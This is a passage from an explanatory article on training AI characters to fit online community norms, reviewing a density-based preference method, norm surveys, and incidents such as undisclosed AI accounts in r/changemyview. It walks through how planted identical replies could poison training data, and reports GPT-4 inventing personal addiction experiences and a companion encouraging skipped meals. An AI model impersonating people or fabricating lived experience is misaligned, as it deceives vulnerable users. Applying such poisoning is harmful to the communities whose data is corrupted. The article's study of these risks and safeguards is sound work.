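| Zurich accounts | No | None | Only after the experiment, by an anonymous address | Reddit, which missed some |
| Meta's profiles | Yes, by a label | Meta's own, as owner of the sites | Yes | Meta; blocking was faulty |
| MJ Rathbun | Yes, on its website | None | No, until the operator came forward anonymously | Maintainers could reject its code but not delete its blog post |
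| Neuro-sama | Yes | Viewers choose to watch | Yes | Twitch and Vedal |

Disclosure was the easiest condition to meet, and two of the characters that caused offence had disclosed that they were AI. Disclosure did help communities enforce their rules. Shambaugh could apply Matplotlib's rule to the code at once because he knew an AI had sent it, while the moderators of r/changemyview couldn't enforce theirs for four months. Jaidka and Ahmed also conclude that disclosure is not enough. They suggest that future research guidelines may need to require consultation with the community and forbid AI systems from impersonating people in places meant for debate.

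A rule that requires a human in the loop gives a community somebody to talk to only if that is part of the human's role. A researcher read every Zurich comment before it was posted, but answered to the research team, and no community member knew the researcher existed. Matplotlib's maintainers want a contributor who can explain the code, learn from a review and take the blame if the code breaks something, and MJ Rathbun's operator did none of these things.

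r/changemyview's ban and Matplotlib's human-in-the-loop requirement came before the incidents, so the changes since then have mostly been about enforcement. Reddit told Research Live that it had improved its automated tools for finding such accounts. In May 2025 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would use outside services to check that users were human. Such a check might stop a fully automated account, but not a person who passes it and then pastes in a model's comments. Alpert and Adams describe moderators banning bots and members setting limits of their own, and point out that most of this work falls on volunteers.

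The University of Zurich has promised to coordinate with communities, the change that would have made the most difference to its own researchers. Coordinating may also prevent less research than they feared. The moderators of r/changemyview sent Retraction Watch a list of studies the forum had taken part in, and said they were happy to help researchers who asked first.

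## 2026: Inferring a community's norms from the replies it accepts

Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) did ask the moderators of r/changemyview first, and got access to private records of their decisions. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, they compared those decisions with the forum's rules and with the opinions of 798 members, and found wide gaps. An operator who wants a character to follow a community's norms therefore has to decide which norms it should learn.

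Social scientists call what people commonly do a descriptive norm, and what people think others ought to do an injunctive norm. *The Role of Network Structure and Initial Group Norm Distributions* (2019) gives the example of recycling, which people may agree everybody should do although many of them don't. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) treats a community's written rules as a kind of injunctive norm. But an operator has reason to keep the rules separate from injunctive norms, because members can support a rule and still dislike how moderators apply it.

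On r/changemyview, what people do, what members approve of and what the rules require all differ. The forum's first rule says that a reply to a post must challenge its author's view. Members rated their support for this rule at 4.5 out of 5 on average, but people still post replies that break it. Moderators removed 80% of the comments that users reported for breaking it. Koshy and colleagues showed members some of these reported comments before showing them the rules. Members expected moderators to remove 39% of them and, by the published counts, wanted only about 36% removed.

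If Bram, the teasing baker, had permission to post there, the rule would require him to argue with every post he answered. Going by members' judgements of real comments, he could often simply agree, and moderators would then probably delete his comment if anyone reported it. (Reported comments are more disputed than most, so the gap may be narrower for ordinary ones.)

### Rules, removals and consultation

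Written rules are the easiest source to learn from, where they exist. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, examined 307,543 English-language subreddits (Reddit forums) and found published rules in only about a third. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) found that prohibitions were more common than instructions on what to do, although two thirds of communities had both. A character can obey every prohibition and still be unpleasant to talk to. Rules also change. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) followed subreddits up to July 2023 and found that the most changeable groups had switched between types of rule system about twice, and the others about once.

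Moderators' past removals show how they apply the rules. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) used 51,000 moderated conversations to train software that detects rule-breaking. Considering the community and the earlier conversation improved detection by nearly 50%. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) trained a separate classifier on each subreddit's deletions and then scored individual expressions, so that people could see unwritten criteria. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that, in six large communities including r/changemyview, giving one model past decisions along with the written rules raised its accuracy at picking the exact rule by 12.35 percentage points.

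Comments that moderators left alone are much weaker evidence of a community's norms. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) searched 97 of the most popular subreddits for comments that most large subreddits prohibit, such as personal attacks and bigotry. Moderators had removed only 4.86% of them in 2016–17 and 10.54% in December 2020. In the later sample, about one in 23 comments still online was a violation. Some subreddits deliberately allow such comments, but that can't account for all of them. A character that learned from everything left online would also learn from these violations.

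An operator can also ask people directly, and Koshy and colleagues' survey is a usable model. Each member saw five reported comments with the posts they belonged to, and said for each what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the moderators had done. Members then tried to pick the forum's five rules from a list that also contained five from other subreddits. After that, they saw the real rules, rated their support for each, and marked which of the five comments broke them.

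Members recognised the real rules fairly well, picking them 82% of the time on average and the decoys 30%. Average support for the five rules ranged from 3.5 to 4.5. But the correlation between members' opinions of a comment and the moderators' decision was only 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two members judging the same comment disagreed about whether to remove it about 30% of the time. So even a well-run consultation may reveal a divided community. A consultation also depends on cooperation, and most of the 20 moderation teams the researchers approached were uncomfortable sharing their records.

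Anthropic has consulted people on a larger scale, asking members of the public to help write the principles used to train a model. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the resulting model performed at least as well as one trained on the company's own principles. The article objects that this is a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants chose would govern everybody. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the paper on the project, acknowledges that showing participants examples of the model's behaviour would have helped them connect abstract principles to results. *Botender* (2025) starts from concrete cases instead. It helps members of a community design their own bot, and uses a language model to point out instructions that might do harm, for instance by replacing personal recognition with automated replies.

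Explicit rewards, like those Cobot's residents gave him, are judgements of the character itself, but most people give very few. Upvotes, replies and other signs of acceptance are far more plentiful. To learn from them, an operator needs the community's own data, because language models are bad at guessing what a community likes. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could separate comments in the top 5% by score from those in the bottom 70%, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. The measure was how often a model ranked a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one, so guessing would give 0.50. Prompting a large model reached 0.62 at best, while a much smaller model trained on each community's comments reached 0.74.

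With simple prompts, the large models missed more than 80% of the comments that the communities valued. They tended to reject inside jokes, casual humour and personal experience, which suggests that a good system prompt may not be enough for Bram to recognise when a forum wants teasing. Ranking comments by how inoffensive they were scored 0.45, worse than guessing, which shows that politeness is a poor substitute for knowing the community. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, so they show little about what these communities like now.

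### Density-guided response optimization

Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose a way to train a character on acceptance signals without asking anyone to compare replies. They reason that if a community repeatedly accepts similar replies in similar situations, a new reply that resembles them will probably fit in. The method has five steps:

1. Collect replies that the community accepted, along with the messages they answered. Software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each reply is then a point in space.
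2. For a new message, find the 150 most similar past contexts and take the replies that the community accepted there.
3. Score each candidate reply by how closely those accepted replies cluster around it. This score is its density.
4. Form pairs of candidates and treat the one with the higher density as the preferred reply.
5. Train the character on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a standard method that makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. Operators normally need people to choose the preferred reply.

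The density of a candidate x, given n accepted replies, is

density(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−dⱼ² / 2σ²).

Here dⱼ is the distance from the candidate to accepted reply j, and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. (Gerard and Volkova name this kernel without writing it out, and this is its standard form. They use the logarithm of the density, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

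Suppose someone posts a picture of a flat loaf, and the software finds three accepted replies to similar posts. Bram's model writes two candidates. With σ set to 1, they score as follows:

| Candidate | Distances to the accepted replies | Contributions | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joke, then advice on proofing | 1, 1, 1 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.61 |
| A joke alone | 0.5, 2, 2 | 0.88, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.38 |

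The method gives the joke with advice a higher density, although the joke alone is closer to one of the accepted replies. If σ is 0.5 instead, the joke with advice has a density of 0.14 and the joke alone has 0.20, so the ranking reverses. σ therefore determines whether one close match counts for more than several moderate ones. Gerard and Volkova set it with the "median heuristic", a common rule based on the typical distance between points.

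### How well density predicts votes

Gerard and Volkova tested the idea on pairs of replies to the same Reddit post, checking how often the reply favoured by members' votes had the higher density. Guessing would be right half the time. The table compares their method with a version that used a random sample of replies from the whole community instead of replies from similar contexts, and with a reward model trained on labelled preferences.

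| Subreddit | Whole community | Similar contexts | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/askbaking | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 51% | 57% | 72% |
| r/askhistorians | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/changemyview | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/asksocialscience | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 49% | 65% | 72% |

Density was right 57% to 72% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% for the supervised model. Looking at similar contexts helped everywhere, presumably because a good answer about yeast differs from a good answer about knives. On r/askhistorians density nearly matched the supervised model, but on r/askculinary it was wrong for 43% of pairs. If training pairs were equally unreliable there, the character would be learning the less popular reply almost half the time.

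In Gerard and Volkova's tests, the method needs little data to reach 95% of its peak accuracy, from 50 pairs on r/askhr to 1,450 on r/askhistorians. On r/askculinary, however, that threshold is only about 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

Accuracy was generally higher when the votes were more lopsided. Gerard and Volkova take this as evidence that density reflects the community's judgement and isn't just higher for certain replies regardless of context. It is some evidence, but a simpler bias could produce the same pattern. If density were higher for long replies and voters liked them too, accuracy would also be highest where the votes were most one-sided.

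The test is also limited because the method compared each candidate with accepted replies that included both the winners and the losers from the training pairs. The results therefore show that more typical replies tend to get more votes, but not that the replies a community accepts lie in a different place from those it rejects.

"Preferred" here means only that a reply got more votes. The test pairs come from a dataset posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by a user called kawine. According to the dataset's description, the labels are based on comments' scores and posting times. Timing matters because earlier comments get more exposure. Nobody asked the voters why they liked a reply, or other members whether they agreed.

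Gerard and Volkova then trained Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on pairs chosen by density. This produced much of the accuracy gain that the same model got from pairs labelled by votes. When they repeated the experiment with four other models of up to eight billion parameters, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. All of these models are much smaller than those behind the leading characters of 2026.

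### The head-to-head comparisons

The researchers next applied the method to communities with no labelled pairs. These were eating-disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and groups on the Russian-language network VK that documented a conflict. They compared the density-trained model with three alternatives, all using Pythia-2.8B. The figures show how often judges preferred the density-trained model, so 50% would be a tie.

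| Community | Against the unadapted model | Against examples in the prompt | Against fine-tuning on the community's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict groups, VK | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

Density training won every comparison, but its lead over ordinary fine-tuning was small. On Reddit, its win rate against fine-tuning was 53.8%, plus or minus 3.1 points, so the true rate could be only just above 50%. (The 53.8% is from the paper's table of results, but its text gives 58.8%.) Much of the advantage over the unadapted model probably came from learning the community's language, which fine-tuning also provides.

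AI models did most of the judging. GPT-5-nano, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged every comparison three times, with the order of the replies shuffled. Three human experts per community judged a sample of 200 examples to check the AI judgments. The AI judges together agreed with the experts' majority 78.4% of the time. The experts agreed only moderately among themselves, so this level of agreement reasonably supports using AI judges to measure what the experts were measuring.

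The two criteria were relevance, meaning whether a reply suited the message and the community's norms, and authenticity, meaning whether it sounded like the community. Neither measures whether a reply was safe, which matters more in an eating-disorder group. The trained models never posted in any of these communities, so members had no chance to accept or reject their replies.

### From accepted to preferred

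The method depends on what Gerard and Volkova call the acceptance–preference correspondence, the assumption that replies a community repeatedly accepts are more likely to match its preferences. They add that acceptance is not endorsement or consent. An operator who releases a character trained this way also assumes that the community would welcome such replies from the character, and that receiving them would be good for members.

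The simplest problem is silence, because a member who reads a reply and moves on may have liked it, disliked it or barely noticed it, and someone who left the group because of its tone no longer reacts at all. Some reactions are also misleading. On the eating-disorder forums, replies and continued threads were treated as signs of acceptance, but an angry correction is also a reply, and a quarrel can keep a thread going for days. Votes also mean different things in different communities. *ValueScope* (2024) found that political subreddits rewarded comments more sparingly than others and suggests that their rules against organised or disproportionate voting may be the reason.

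Unequal participation is harder to see in the results because the density formula counts replies, not people. If three regulars wrote 90 of the 150 accepted replies and 60 other members wrote one each, the three regulars would supply 60% of the evidence. Regulars may have different opinions from everyone else. In Koshy and colleagues' survey, more active members were more likely to support all five rules, and people with more removed comments were less likely to. A single average can hide such differences. *CommunityBench* (2026), a test built from 12,149 examples in 6,919 communities, deliberately includes both cases where members agree and cases where they are split.

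Coordinated provocateurs could exploit the formula by planting identical replies, which all land on the same point. Suppose the genuine replies to some kind of message vary, so that a good candidate is at distance 1 from each of them, and σ is 1. Each genuine reply then adds 0.61 to the candidate's score, while each planted copy of an insult adds 1 to the insult's score. If the two groups are too far apart to affect each other's scores, the insult wins with 57 planted copies among the 150 replies, even though the other 93 are sincere.

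The attackers would also need votes or replies to make the insults look accepted, but they could supply those themselves. Their best target would be a rare subject, like a classmate's full name on SimSimi, because few genuine contexts would compete with theirs. Gerard and Volkova warn about such manipulation but did not test it. User-level trust scores like those Ju and colleagues tried could catch some of the attackers.

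A community can also sincerely prefer something harmful. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) warns that online communities may normalise or encourage disordered eating, and that models trained on their text may repeat it as ordinary nutritional advice. In a group where members cheer each other through fasts, "You can do it" would be close to many accepted replies, and a suggestion to see a doctor might be far from all of them. The method would then train a companion to respond as Replika did when Juneja and Lomidze's simulated users vowed to skip meals. Gerard and Volkova worked with clinical experts to prepare their data, and acknowledge that the method reproduces harmful norms by design.

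### Who may say it

The same words can be acceptable from one speaker but not from another. An embedding of a reply's text doesn't record whether a person or a program wrote it, so identical replies from a recovering patient and from Bram get the same density.

In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) studied five subreddits about recovery from opioid use. They drew up a list of norms from the written rules, earlier research, and a comparison of the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to 50 posts. Unlike a density score, such a list is in words, so members can read it and object. One norm was to share your own experience. When GPT-4 answered 17,341 posts from these communities, about 30% of its replies followed that norm by inventing an experience. "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself," it wrote in one reply, referring to Suboxone, a medicine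 for opioid addiction. In another, it described its own starting dose and advised the user to try a lower one.

GPT-4 also adopted words such as "addicts". Members sometimes use these words jokingly about themselves, but they can be stigmatising when software uses them. In both cases, a reply that matched the community more closely was worse for the person receiving it. GPT-4 had no density training, so these results don't measure how often Gerard and Volkova's models would invent a past, but judges who reward authenticity could easily reward an invented one.

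Some communities have rules about who or what made a post. Lloyd and colleagues found that the number of subreddits with rules on AI more than doubled between July 2023 and November 2024. By then, 1.2% of all subreddits had such rules, compared with 17% of the largest 1%. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes subreddits that ban all AI-generated art and one, r/aianimeart, that accepts nothing else. The lack of a rule doesn't mean AI is allowed. Lloyd and colleagues found AI rules less common in communities devoted to social support, where an undisclosed AI character could do a lot of harm.

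Posts can also be a misleading guide to a community's norms. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) compared 24 art subreddits that banned AI images with 33 that did not mention them. People had openly posted 4,458 AI-generated images in the subreddits with a ban and 1,540 in the others. The bans may have been a response to the number of AI images. A program that learned norms only from posts would wrongly rate AI images as more acceptable in the subreddits that banned them.

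### Safeguards

Gerard and Volkova recommend using density to study a community, not to deploy a character, unless the community consents, governance is explicit and members can seek redress. They think the method best suits large, stable communities whose values fit the operator's aims, and that small, divided, fast-changing or harmful ones still need human supervision. This leaves a gap in the case for the method, because they developed it partly for sensitive groups where asking people to label replies is difficult or unethical, and some of those groups are the ones that most need supervision.

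An operator should therefore read the community's rules and ask the moderators for permission before collecting any replies. If they agree, the character should say that it is an AI. The operator should also remove claims of personal experience from the character's training examples, even if those claims were popular with members.

Safety limits have to come from outside the density score. For an eating-disorder group, clinicians could describe the replies to exclude, and software could remove them before forming any pairs. The operator would still need to check the finished character's replies, because a model can combine harmless examples into harmful advice. To reduce the influence of regulars and attackers, the operator can give each author the same total weight and count near-identical replies only once. This wouldn't stop a patient attacker with many accounts, so a person should review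 sudden changes in what a community seems to accept before the next round of training.

A minimum density would let the software discard a pair of candidate replies, instead of training on it, when both are far from anything the community has accepted. In one failure that Gerard and Volkova report, somebody wrote that specialist pharmacies could sell semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, because of a shortage. A member who mentioned having taken the Hippocratic oath replied that nobody could guarantee the safety of these versions. The two computer-generated candidates were a question from a supposed pharmacist and a definition of the keto diet. Both were far from the accepted replies, and the method ranked the definition higher.

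To check the rest, the operator could show members pairs of candidate replies without the scores, as Koshy and colleagues did with real comments, and count how often they choose the higher-density reply. The sample should include people who rarely post and people whose comments moderators have removed. If those members choose the lower-density reply half the time, the score predicts their preferences no better than chance.

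The operator needs to repeat the check because a community's norms can change faster than its data. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* mentions that whether moderators allow jokes can depend on how serious the situation is. If Bram were trained on a year of well-received teasing, he might keep teasing in a thread about a member's death. The moderators should be able to switch him off themselves immediately, without waiting for the operator to retrain him.
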